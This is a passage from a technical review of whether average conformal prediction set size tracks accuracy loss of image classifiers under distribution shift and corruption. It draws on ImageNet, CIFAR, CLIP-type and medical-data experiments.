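The correlation table omits RAPS for the ResNets because those results look unreliable. ResNet-50's average set size falls from 3.78 on clean photographs to 2.25 on V2, even though its accuracy drops. Kasa and Taylor gave the ResNets a light penalty (λ = 0.01, starting after the fifth label) and the transformers a heavier one (λ = 0.1, starting after the second), so RAPS sizes are not comparable between the two groups. These settings do not explain the fall, because Kasa and Taylor describe no change of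 penalty between clean and shifted images.

RAPS sets could shrink at a fixed threshold only if the model's outputs became sharper on many images, yet on the same photographs ResNet-50's LAC sets grow by a fifth and its APS sets grow from 9.1 labels to 15.8. On V2, RAPS covers fewer true labels than LAC for both ResNets but more for every transformer. One possible explanation is that the clean and shifted runs for the ResNets used different penalties or thresholds, although nothing in the paper confirms this. It seems safest not to count the fall in RAPS set size as evidence either way.

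### Fewer classes can change the average too

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each contain only 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes, while the thresholds come from photographs of all thousand. If a dataset's 200 classes have unusually large or small sets even in ordinary photographs, the average set size will change for reasons unrelated to drawing style or difficulty. A proper baseline would be the average set size on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

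The second half of Kasa and Taylor's study shows how much the mix of classes can affect average set size. It uses PlantNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs in which a few common species make up most of the images. For ViT-B, the average LAC set has 1.56 labels when every photograph counts equally and 2.42 when every species does. With APS, the averages are 12.4 and 98.5. If rare species became as common as the others, average set size would rise by these amounts without any species looking different. Accuracy would also fall, from 82% to 36%, so the larger sets would at least correctly indicate a loss of accuracy.

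The smaller number of classes may also explain the two APS results in which sets shrink as accuracy falls. DeiT-S's APS sets average 90.5 labels on clean photographs, 73.5 on ImageNet-R and 69.4 on ImageNet-A, although its accuracy drops from 81% to 46% and 26%. These sets are so large because the model spreads a little probability over many labels. The paper doesn't make clear whether the sets could still include any of the thousand labels on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. If the evaluation removed the 800 labels not used in each dataset, the sets would lose many of those low-probability labels and could shrink even as the model's predictions became less certain.

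ResNet-50's 0.03% accuracy on ImageNet-A reflects how the makers selected the images as much as any general difficulty. The model's LAC sets are nonetheless smaller there than on ImageNet-R, where its accuracy is 36%, so images that a model misclassifies do not necessarily produce uncertain predictions.

A watermark gives a less ambiguous test, because it leaves the classes unchanged. ImageNet-W is the validation set with a translucent watermark added to each photograph, and some models have learned to rely on such marks. The two ResNets lost 27 and 30 points of accuracy, and their LAC sets grew by 50% and 58%. The transformers lost between 5 and 7 points, and their sets grew by 3% to 7%. This is the best case for the proposal, because the sets grew much more for the models that lost much more accuracy.

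### Foundation models

All six of these models were trained mainly to classify ImageNet images. Later benchmarks tested foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections and then used for many tasks. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) examined 17 of them, training a single classification layer on top of each unchanged model. On ordinary ImageNet, the more accurate models tended to have smaller sets. With LAC, average set size ranged from 4.24 labels for a small VICReg network to 1.18 for DINOv2-G, the most accurate model.

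They then tested three of the models on shifted images, calibrating on ImageNet. The table gives the average LAC set size, with coverage in brackets. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of all thousand ImageNet classes.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg (convolutional) | 3.08 (90%) | 3.15 (87%) | 3.49 (83%) | 5.84 (76%) | 8.43 (53%) |
| CLIP (transformer) | 3.03 (90%) | 2.88 (88%) | 3.16 (88%) | 3.38 (89%) | 6.79 (65%) |
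| DINOv2-B (transformer) | 1.36 (90%) | 1.38 (88%) | 1.35 (88%) | 1.31 (87%) | 1.63 (65%) |

These results closely resemble the older ones. The convolutional model's sets grow at every step as coverage falls. DINOv2-B, the strongest of the three models on ordinary ImageNet, shows almost no change in average set size on V2, sketches or renderings. On ImageNet-A, its coverage falls by 25 points and its average set size grows by about a quarter of a label, which is far less than the uncertainty given for that average (±1.76).

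Fillioux and colleagues report coverage on the shifted images but not accuracy, so their experiment cannot directly test whether set size tracks accuracy. They also write that they tested each model on the version of ImageNet used for adaptation, which suggests that they fitted the classification layer to each shifted dataset. An operator without labels could not do this. Such fitting might explain why CLIP's APS sets shrink from 9.5 labels to 6.8 on V2.

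Sharma and Dutta avoided this problem by using CLIP and two related models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, without further training. These models classify an image by comparing it with the text of each class name. With the APS threshold fixed, all three models' sets grew on V2 and again on sketches.

| Model | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: sketches | APS size: clean | APS size: V2 | APS size: sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
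| CLIP | 67.5% | 48.3% | 11.5 | 15.8 | 26.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.5% | 56.1% | 5.5 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| SigLIP | 75.4% | 66.3% | 5.0 | 7.2 | 9.3 |

This is the best recent support for the proposal under natural shift. The sketch results cover all thousand classes. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, and average set size roughly doubled or more. Monitoring average set size would have detected the accuracy loss in all three models.

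Set size also distinguishes easy sketches from hard ones. SigLIP gives a one-label set to 41% of the sketches and classifies 92% of these correctly, compared with 66% of all the sketches. This makes the average set size over a whole batch more likely to rise when accuracy falls, but does not guarantee it.

The average set size alone is still a poor guide to accuracy. Sharma and Dutta tested three further models of the same general type, MetaCLIP, DataComp and DFN, which all classify between 60% and 61% of the sketches correctly, yet their APS sets average 16.3, 10.1 and 7.4 labels respectively. CLIP's sets average 7.3 labels even on clean photographs that it classifies correctly, against about 3 for OpenCLIP and SigLIP, because its probabilities are flatter. An alarm level that suits one model would be useless for another, so each model needs its own baseline.

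That baseline is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. When Fillioux and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 1.1 and recalculated the threshold, DINOv2-B's APS average on ordinary ImageNet rose from 7.5 labels to 10.5, although its accuracy did not change. The move to V2 had raised the average only to 9.5. A software update that slightly rescales a model's outputs could therefore look worse than a real shift if the operator kept the old baseline. The temperature change did not affect LAC sets.

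### Recalibrated benchmarks give the wrong impression

In many published tables of set size under shift, the threshold changes from one dataset to the next. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) reports that CLIP's average LAC set grows from 4.1 labels on ImageNet to 7.3 on V2 and 24.1 on ImageNet-A, as accuracy falls from 64% to 56% and 32%. Coverage stays within half a point of 90% on all three datasets. A threshold calibrated on ordinary ImageNet would be unlikely to achieve that, so the experiment must have recalibrated on labelled images from each dataset. Its results therefore don't show how well set size would signal accuracy loss under a fixed threshold.

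As in Zhang and Bates's experiments, recalibration makes average set size rise when accuracy falls. Even on V2, a mild shift, the recalibrated APS average for CLIP rises by 72%, from 13.9 labels to 24.0, while Sharma and Dutta's fixed threshold gave a rise of 37% for a slightly different version of CLIP. Anyone with enough labels to recalibrate could also measure accuracy directly, so the larger rise is of no use for monitoring.

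*Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) matches the operator's situation because it computes the threshold once, on 25,000 clean photographs, and uses no labels after that. Some of its methods update the model on the shifted images, so its set sizes are comparable with a monitor's only where both the threshold and the model are left unchanged.

### Whether stronger models weaken the signal

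With LAC, there are good reasons to expect set size to track accuracy loss less closely in larger models. DINOv2-G averages only 1.18 labels per set on ordinary ImageNet, and a model with sets this small has few wrong labels near its cut-off that a shift could bring in. Among the transformers Kasa and Taylor tested, the larger version of each model has the lower correlation between accuracy loss and set size. Among the ResNets, the correlation is higher for the larger model (+0.83) than for the smaller (+0.62), so greater size does not weaken the signal in every family.

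None of these studies separates the effect of accuracy from the effects of architecture and training data. In Kasa and Taylor's study, the two least accurate models are also the only convolutional ones. Fillioux and colleagues' CLIP model partly counters the idea that accuracy alone matters, because it was the least accurate of their three on ordinary ImageNet, yet its LAC sets changed little on V2 and sketches. A convincing test would train one architecture to several levels of accuracy on the same data and apply the same shifts to each version.

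With APS, average set size has so far continued to track accuracy loss in newer models. SigLIP, the most accurate of Sharma and Dutta's three main models, had the smallest rise in set size on sketches, but it also lost the least accuracy. They found that going from the smallest to the largest CLIP model raises accuracy on sketches from 48% to 61% and cuts the average set from 26.7 labels to 15.2. A better model would be expected to produce smaller sets on sketches. Whether the warning has weakened depends on how far the larger model's average rises above its own average on clean images.

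## Does average set size rise steadily as image corruption gets worse?

The corruption benchmarks ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C add noise, blur, fog and other damage to ordinary test photographs at five levels of severity. They suit this question because the classes and scenes stay the same as the damage increases. If average set size tracks accuracy loss, it should rise at each level.

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, called set size, or "width", "a natural proxy to detect dataset shift". They built their sets as in APS, including the label that crosses the threshold, but set the threshold to 0.95 by hand instead of calibrating it conformally. Each set therefore contains at least 95% of the predicted probability, and none is empty. Coverage on the original images depends on the model, and for a plain network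 it is 99.7% on MNIST and about 95% on ImageNet. The results are still relevant to monitoring because the threshold stays the same under shift.

The study compared seven ways of producing the probabilities. One was stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each of a network's weights and averages the predictions over them. Another was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The figures below for shifted data are averages over all severity levels. The MNIST digits were rotated by 15 to 180 degrees.

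| Images | Network | Size: original | Size: shifted | Coverage: original | Coverage: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotated | plain | 1.03 | 1.75 | 99.7% | 47% |
| MNIST, rotated | SVI | 1.55 | 4.85 | 99.97% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10-C | plain | 1.26 | 1.79 | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10-C | temperature-scaled | 1.60 | 2.64 | 98.5% | 90% |
| ImageNet-C | plain | 11.0 | 80.7 | 95% | 85% |
| ImageNet-C | ensemble | 13.1 | 105.4 | 97% | 92% |

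Kompa and colleagues tabulate 34 comparisons across all seven methods and all the image shifts. Average set size rose and coverage fell in every one.

How much the sets grow is harder to interpret. On rotated digits, the plain network's sets grew by 0.7 labels and more than half missed the true label, while SVI's grew by 3.3 labels and fewer than a third missed it. SVI kept more of its coverage, and its sets grew more because its probabilities spread out more when the digits looked unfamiliar. Temperature scaling cannot change a network's accuracy, yet on CIFAR-10-C the scaled network's sets grew about twice as much as the plain network's.

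Kompa and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9 between average set size and shift, but only for SVI and one kind of shift. They slid MNIST digits sideways, and pixels that left one edge re-entered at the other. The images are 28 pixels wide, so the damage is greatest at a shift of 14 pixels, when the edge cuts the digit in half, and decreases after that. The correlation compares set size with distance from that peak, so it measures how closely set size follows severity and doesn't directly measure how closely it follows accuracy. SVI was the only method whose average set size tracked the amount of shift on this dataset. The ImageNet results don't include SVI applied to a whole network, only to the last layer.

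The rotation results are in some ways better evidence for the proposal, because set size followed the difficulty of the digits more closely than it followed the angle, as a useful monitor should. Beyond about 120 degrees, the sets shrink again and coverage recovers, probably because some digits, such as 0 and 8, look the same upside down.

They concluded that widths grew too little to maintain the coverage seen on the original images. For monitoring, however, the average width only has to rise visibly, and with these sets it did.

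### LAC sets grow at moderate severity and shrink at high severity

The results for LAC are very different. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) developed a way to set thresholds for classes with no calibration examples, and used ImageNet-C as a stress test. They calibrated on clean photographs with a 90% coverage target, then tested 15 corruptions at severities 3 and 5.

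The default model is SimCLRv2, a network pre-trained on images without labels and then given a linear classification layer. On clean photographs, its prediction sets had an average size of 1.21 and coverage of 90.1%. These figures are probably the baseline for the corruption results, which are reported without naming the model. The last row of the table gives averages over all 15 corruptions, calculated from the published figures.

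| Corruption | Coverage: severity 3 | Size | Empty sets | Coverage: severity 5 | Size | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 84% | 1.35 | 6% | 75% | 1.36 | 10% |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 1.37 | 9% | 52% | 1.31 | 18% |
| Elastic transform | 71% | 1.36 | 11% | 26% | 1.42 | 16% |
| Fog | 63% | 1.35 | 14% | 36% | 1.16 | 26% |
| Motion blur | 51% | 1.21 | 24% | 22% | 0.89 | 43% |
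| Gaussian noise | 51% | 1.27 | 20% | 10% | 0.64 | 55% |
| Contrast | 60% | 1.30 | 17% | 5% | 0.32 | 76% |
| Average of all 15 | 56% | 1.27 | 18% | 28% | 0.96 | 38% |

At severity 3, the average set size is above the clean value for 11 of the 15 corruptions, so an alarm triggered by rising set size could have worked for most of them. At severity 5, it is above the clean value for only 3. From severity 3 to severity 5, the average falls for 13 of the 15 corruptions.

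The rank correlation between average set size and coverage, calculated from the same figures, is about +0.86 across the 30 combinations of corruption and severity. Smaller sets therefore tended to have worse coverage, the reverse of the pattern the monitoring proposal depends on. The correlation is also strongly positive within each severity (about +0.83 at severity 3 and +0.92 at severity 5), so the difference between severities does not fully explain it.

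Octadion and colleagues report coverage but not accuracy, and under LAC a model can lose coverage just by becoming less confident. Accuracy almost certainly fell too on images this badly corrupted, but their results do not show by how much.

If a camera lens slowly misted over with the same effect as the fog corruption, the average set size would rise from 1.21 to 1.35 and later drop to 1.16. On the way down it would pass through 1.21 again, at a point where coverage is probably between 63% and 36%. An operator who checked the monitor then would see a normal reading. This was measured for motion blur at severity 3, where the average set size was 1.21 and coverage was 51%.

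The elastic transform, which warps parts of the image, is the main exception to the positive correlation, which rises to about +0.96 without it. At severity 5, it has the largest average set size of all 30 combinations (1.42) but only 26% coverage. An alarm for rising set size would have gone off correctly here, but it would have been little help in judging how serious the damage was, because brightness at severity 5 has nearly the same average set size (1.36) and 75% coverage.

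### Empty sets are a better signal than the average

Average set size rises at first because sets gain more wrong labels than they lose right ones. It later falls because the number of wrong labels levels off while the number of right labels keeps dropping. On clean photographs, a set contains an average of 0.90 right labels and 0.31 wrong ones. These averages are 0.56 and 0.71 at severity 3, and 0.28 and 0.68 at severity 5.

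Almost all of the later fall in average set size comes from empty sets, whose share rises from 18% at severity 3 to 38% at severity 5. Non-empty sets hardly change in size, averaging about 1.56 labels at severity 3 and 1.54 at severity 5.

Strongly altered contrast is the most extreme case, with coverage of 5.3%, an average set size of 0.317 and empty sets for 75.7% of the images. Octadion and colleagues give a LAC threshold of 0.966 for their main ImageNet experiment, so a label needs a probability of at least 3.4% to enter a set. If the corruption test used a similar threshold, none of the thousand labels reached about 3.4% for three quarters of these images. The model would have been very uncertain about those images, even though the average set size under this corruption was about a quarter of the clean value.

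Counting empty sets would have given a much clearer warning. Their share rises between severities 3 and 5 for all 15 corruptions, including the two for which average size also rises. Its rank correlation with coverage is about −0.92, so more empty sets went with worse coverage. A share above 10% also shows that coverage on that batch is below 90%. The share exceeds 10% for 28 of the 30 combinations, although only narrowly for brightness at severity 5. An average size below 0.90 would also prove that coverage is below 90%, but only seven combinations have one.

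Some conformal methods remove this warning by putting the top label into every empty set. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, make this change for a mathematical reason and point out its drawback. On images with strongly altered contrast, the change would raise the average set size from 0.32 to 1.07. An average of 0.32 looks strange, but 1.07 could easily come from a model that is nearly always sure of its answer.

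Chau and colleagues note that reporting a second number, the conformal credibility, can keep the information. Credibility is the largest p-value among the labels. A label's p-value is the share of calibration scores at least as large as that label's score, counting the new input as one of them. In the animal example from the start, photograph A's top label has a score of 0.08. Seven of the nine calibration scores are at least that large, so the photograph's credibility is (7+1)/10 = 0.8. Photograph B's is 0.3 and C's is 0.2. A set is empty when credibility is no higher than α, which was 0.2, so only C's set is empty.

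Average credibility could be worth monitoring alongside the share of empty sets. Under LAC it falls as the top probability falls, even if no label crosses the cut-off. B's set has two labels, but B's credibility of 0.3 already shows that the set is close to empty. Chau and colleagues argue more generally that set size at a single α is a coarse summary, because very different patterns of p-values can give the same set. In their classification experiments, summaries of the whole pattern often ranked inputs by uncertainty better than set size did.

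### APS sets grow as the damage increases

Sharma and Dutta tested APS with CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, calibrating on clean photographs. They used three of the same corruptions, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and motion blur, at all five severities. Averaged over the three corruptions, set size grew with severity for every model, while coverage fell.

| Model | APS size: clean | Coverage: severity 1 | Coverage: severity 5 |
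|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.5 | 90.5% | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.5 | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| SigLIP | 5.0 | 88.5% | 70.0% |

Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the three models' sets averaged between 146 and 271 labels. Octadion and colleagues' LAC sets averaged 0.64 labels under the same type and severity of noise.

The choice of score can explain why average set size moves in opposite directions. Heavy noise flattens the model's probabilities, which eventually empties LAC sets but keeps enlarging APS sets.

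The two studies also used different models, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the model. Two other results suggest that the score matters more. Kompa and colleagues' plain network was an ordinary classifier, not a CLIP-type model, but its sets also grew on ImageNet-C, from 11 labels to 81, because they came from running totals. In Kasa and Taylor's corruption averages, altered contrast shrank DeiT-B's LAC sets but enlarged its APS sets on the same photographs.

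Even with APS sets of well over a hundred labels, SigLIP's coverage was only 53% under the strongest Gaussian noise. LAC did worse, with coverage between 15% and 32% under strong corruption. For monitoring, the important difference is that APS sets became conspicuously large as coverage fell, while LAC sets can become small.

### The damage is visible in the scores even when the sets shrink

In Siahkali and colleagues' noise experiment, a fixed threshold produced smaller sets on MNIST and CIFAR-10 even though coverage fell. For comparison, they recomputed the threshold from labelled noisy images, which brought coverage back to about 80%.

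| Images | Noise strength | Size: fixed threshold | Size: recomputed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 1.6 | 0.45 | 3.18 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.41 | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 4.52 | 5.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 4.95 | 10.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 5.01 | 17.05 |

At the strongest noise, MNIST sets had to include more than five of the ten digits to reach 80% coverage, but sets built with the fixed threshold contained fewer than 0.5 digits on average. The fixed-threshold average did rise on CIFAR-100, but only slightly, while the required size tripled.

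An operator cannot recompute the threshold without labels, but can use the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability across the classes. Siahkali and colleagues tried an existing method that rescales the conformal scores by entropy and needs no labels from the noisy images. On CIFAR-10, the method's average set size rose from 0.95 to 1.18 and then 1.24 as its coverage fell from 77% to 61% and then 39%. The model's outputs therefore reflected the damage, even though average set size fell slightly under the ordinary fixed threshold.

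The entropy method only partly solves the problem. On MNIST, its average set size rose from 2.01 to 3.21 and then fell to 3.11 at the strongest noise, even though coverage dropped from 80% to 62% over that last step. On CIFAR-10, the rise was small compared with the loss of coverage.

### Blurred cars and food: accuracy measured directly

Most of these results compare set size with coverage, but Sharma and Dutta also ran a smaller experiment in which they reported accuracy at every severity. They calibrated APS for CLIP on clean photographs from Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models, and then blurred the photographs at five severity levels.

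| Blur severity | Accuracy | Coverage | Average APS size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64.4% | 90.2% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 90.8% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 56.4% | 91.2% | 5.7 |
| 3 | 49.4% | 90.6% | 8.8 |
| 4 | 42.4% | 89.7% | 13.2 |
| 5 | 30.5% | 85.7% | 24.8 |

Average set size rises and accuracy falls with every increase in corruption severity, as the monitoring proposal predicts. Set size is a better indicator of the accuracy loss than coverage here. By severity 4 the model has lost 22 percentage points of accuracy, but coverage is still within half a point of its clean value because the sets have grown enough to contain the true label about as often as before.

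Average set size keeps rising as corruption gets worse, but not at a constant rate. It grows by 2.4 labels over the first 8 points of lost accuracy and by 11.6 labels over the last 12. An operator who assumed a constant number of labels per lost point would therefore misjudge either mild or severe accuracy losses.

Sharma and Dutta also tested the other two models at the strongest blur and repeated that test on Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes.

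| Photographs | Model | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: blurred | APS size: clean | APS size: blurred | Coverage: blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | OpenCLIP | 88% | 57% | 1.4 | 6.7 | 79% |
| Cars | SigLIP | 91% | 56% | 1.2 | 10.7 | 79% |
| Food | CLIP | 88% | 59% | 1.6 | 11.8 | 93% |
| Food | OpenCLIP | 87% | 61% | 1.5 | 3.7 | 81% |
| Food | SigLIP | 92% | 60% | 1.4 | 8.5 | 88% |

The sets grew in every case. For CLIP on food, average set size increased sevenfold as accuracy fell by 29 points. Coverage rose from 90% to 93%, so an operator who monitored only coverage would have missed the failure. Unlike coverage, average set size can be measured without labels.

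The same table shows that the increase in average set size does not measure how much accuracy was lost. On food, OpenCLIP lost nearly as much accuracy as CLIP, but its average set grew by 2.2 labels while CLIP's grew by 10.2. OpenCLIP lost about 26 points of accuracy on food and CLIP lost only 8 points on cars, yet the average set grew by a little over two labels in both cases.

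## How can sets stay small while coverage collapses?

The average set size can stay near or below one label while coverage collapses if the model makes confident errors, which are one-label sets that miss the true label, or returns empty sets because no label scores well enough. Both lower coverage, but only confident errors suggest overconfidence. Under LAC, a set is empty when no label has a high enough probability to be included, which can happen even when the probabilities are correct, as in the two-class example with a 90% target.

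*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* found both failures in the same patients. The study trained five classifiers on records from a hospital in India, where 62.5% of patients had chronic kidney disease, and built LAC sets with a 90% coverage target. It then applied them to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, 23 of whom had the disease. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 measurements, which the study filled in with typical values from the Indian data. The patient counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

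| Model | One label, right | One label, wrong | Empty set | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 23 | 74 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes | 24 | 72 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Support vector machine | 21 | 70 | 6 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 20 | 58 | 19 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 22 | 24 | 51 | 0.47 |

Coverage was between 21% and 25% for all five models, but average set size ranged from 0.47 to 1.00. The support vector machine's average was slightly higher in Boston (0.94) than on the Indian test patients (0.92). The number of patients logistic regression classified correctly was exactly the number who had the disease, as would happen if it labelled everyone as diseased.

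With two classes, a one-label LAC set always contains the label with the higher predicted probability. If the predicted probabilities were correct, at least half of these sets would be right. For the first four models, only about a quarter were right, so those models were clearly overconfident. XGBoost's one-label sets were right 22 times out of 46, close to half, and XGBoost gave most patients no label.

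A similar check works for any number of classes. Every label in a LAC set has a probability of at least τ, so if the probabilities are correct,

$$\text{coverage} \ge \tau \times \text{average size}.$$

Empty sets can't violate this inequality because they add nothing to either side. If the true labels arrive later and coverage is clearly lower, the model was overconfident about the labels included in its prediction sets.

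### Noisy digits and noisy photographs fail differently

The image results from the noise experiment by Siahkali and colleagues can be split the same way. With their score, each set has at most one label when the threshold is negative, so the share of empty sets is 1 minus the average size, and the share of confident errors is the average size minus coverage. The table assumes that the threshold was negative in every training run they averaged. It also includes CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer collections of photographs of the same ten classes, with no added noise. The coverage target was 80%.

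| Images | Noise strength | One label, right | One label, wrong | Empty set | Share of one-label sets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 | 72% | 1% | 27% | 1% |
| MNIST | 1.6 | 37% | 8% | 55% | 17% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 24% | 17% | 59% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 76% | 15% | 9% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 52% | 34% | 14% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 30% | 53% | 17% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | none | 66% | 23% | 11% | 26% |
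| CIFAR-10.2 | none | 64% | 25% | 11% | 28% |

Most of the missed labels on MNIST come from empty sets. The average set size barely changes on CIFAR-10 because most of the misses there come from confident errors. This also happens without artificial noise in the two newer collections. ViT-B's LAC sets stay nearly the same size on shifted ImageNet photographs for a similar reason, since wrong labels replaced right ones there too.

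Coverage fails differently on CIFAR-100, because the threshold there is positive and so every set includes the top label. At the strongest noise level, the sets average five labels but still miss the true label 44% of the time.

### What the share of empty sets can tell an operator

If the average size falls because more sets are empty, the model has become less confident, and the operator can see this without labels. If the average size and the share of empty sets both stay near their source values, either nothing has gone wrong or the model is making confident errors, and the operator can't tell which from the sets alone.

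*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) argues that if the permitted error rate is 20% and 20% of the sets are empty, the empty sets should account for all the errors, and most of the other predictions should be correct. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also examine how often one-label sets are wrong. With two classes, every error is either an empty set or a wrong one-label set, so subtracting the share of empty sets from the total error rate gives the share of wrong one-label sets among all predictions.

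That arithmetic is correct, but it requires the total error rate, which is known to be about α only while the coverage guarantee holds. On CIFAR-10 at the strongest noise, 17% of sets are empty. An operator who still assumed a 20% error rate would expect confident errors on about 3% of images, but the true figure is 53%. With the XGBoost kidney model, the operator could at least tell that the total error rate is no longer 10%, because 10% minus 53% is negative.

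Checking a few sets against true labels can show whether small sets still contain the right answer. In a sample of 50 one-label sets from the noisiest CIFAR-10 images, about 32 would be wrong.

### Size follows difficulty if coverage is held constant

The average set size is far more informative when the threshold comes from labelled noisy images, which keeps coverage at 80%. Siahkali and colleagues repeated the test described earlier to compare their own score with LAC.

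| Images | Noise strength | Labels needed for 80% coverage, their score | Labels needed, LAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| MNIST | 1.6 | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 5.36 | 5.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 2.39 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 5.10 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 6.01 | 5.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 10.45 | 9.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 17.34 | 15.92 |

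The required size rises at every step on all three datasets, and the choice between these two scores makes little difference. The required size roughly measures how far down the model's ranking the true label is. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 needed 1.35 and 1.48 labels, while the fixed threshold gave 0.89 on both. But a monitor has no true labels for resetting the threshold.

### Calibrating on the model's own predictions freezes the average

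Using the model's predicted labels instead doesn't help, because with Siahkali and colleagues' score the expected set size is then the same under any shift. The proof of this result, mentioned earlier, is short:

1. The predicted label has a negative score and every other label has a positive one. A threshold taken from the scores of predicted labels is therefore negative, so each new set contains either the predicted label or nothing.
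2. These scores don't involve true labels, and all the inputs come from the same shifted data. The new input's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores.
3. The predicted label gets in if its score is among the k smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. This happens with probability k/(n+1), which is therefore the expected set size.

With an 80% target, the measured average over 41 levels of shift and five training runs was 0.8004.

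Coverage can still vary widely at the same average set size, because it equals k/(n+1) minus the share of inputs whose set contains only a wrong prediction. If half of all predictions are wrong, coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. In the experiments, 11% to 77% of misclassified images received a one-label set.

Recalibrating on predicted labels also keeps the share of empty sets nearly constant for any score that ranks the predicted label first, including LAC. The predicted label enters the set with probability k/(n+1), so about a fraction α of the sets is empty however the data change. With LAC, second labels can still enter, so the average size isn't completely fixed. An operator whose software recalibrates this way would lose the best warning available under LAC.

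### Why networks stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the animal classifier gives a clear photograph of a cat the logits 12, 5, 4 and 3, and gives a photograph of a bridge 2, −5, −6 and −7. The bridge scores ten points lower for every animal, but the softmax assigns "cat" a probability of 99.9% for both photographs.

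*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-100. A network classified one image correctly with a top probability of 1.0. For another image, its top probability was 0.998, but it ranked the true label 27th. Any ordinary cut-off would produce a one-label set for each image.

Some other conformal scores compare the input with each class separately. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) describes such a method, in which an input that resembles none of the classes gets an empty set and counts as an outlier. LAC, however, gives an empty set only when the model spreads its probability over several labels, which it may not do for an unusual input.

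Logits can also grow as inputs move away from the training data. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. As an input is scaled up, each unit eventually stays on or off, and every logit then changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading logits grow equally fast, the gap between them widens without limit and the top probability approaches 100%.

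For example, if a two-class network has a logit gap of 2 at some distance, its top probability is 88%. At three times the distance, the gap could be 6, which gives 99.8%. Real photographs can't be arbitrarily far away because pixel values have a limited range. Heavy noise also often makes the predicted probabilities more even instead of more extreme. The argument proves only that nothing in such a network makes confidence fall with distance.

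A network can also rely on shortcuts, which are features that happened to occur with a class in the training data. If nearly all the wolves in the training photographs stood on snow, the animal classifier may label a dog on snow as a wolf with high confidence. But shortcuts don't always lead to small sets. In the watermark test described earlier, the models that relied most on watermarks lost the most accuracy, and their sets grew by half or more. A plausible explanation is that the watermark and the rest of the photograph pointed to different classes.

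*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that what a model relies on matters. It derives an upper limit on APS coverage that stays the same or falls as the model's "concentration" increases, and treats concentration as a sign of a vulnerable model. Concentration was only weakly related to the size of the shift (a correlation of 0.29, p = 0.49). Because the test is so weak, the evidence is little more than a reason to look at the model as well as the data.

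### A simulation that moved points in one direction only

Set size tracks accuracy loss best when inputs become ambiguous between known classes. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, showed this with three well-separated groups of points on a plane. Their network classified 98.8% of the test points correctly. As they then moved the test points towards each other in steps, the classes increasingly overlapped and the APS sets grew to include the other classes.

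When the points that had been moved furthest were sorted into ten groups by distance from the centre of the other classes, the points closest to the other classes had the largest sets, and those far from the boundary usually had small ones.

Hagos and colleagues moved points only inwards in this simulation. The argument about growing logits implies that sets should be small for points moved outwards, away from all three classes. A point far out on the cat side of a boundary stays on that side, even if it no longer looks like any cat in the training data.

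In their tests on real images, Hagos and colleagues trained three networks to sort images from cervical smears into four categories, and built LAC, APS and RAPS sets with a 95% coverage target. When they added increasing noise to the images, the sets grew only for ResNet-50. When they gave the networks images of bone marrow cells, the sets grew only for EfficientNet-B0. ResNet-18's sets grew in neither test. They conclude that the response depends on the features each network has learned and not on the conformal method. An operator couldn't have used the noise test alone to predict which network's sets would grow on the bone marrow images.

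### Temperature scaling changes APS sizes and leaves the problem in place

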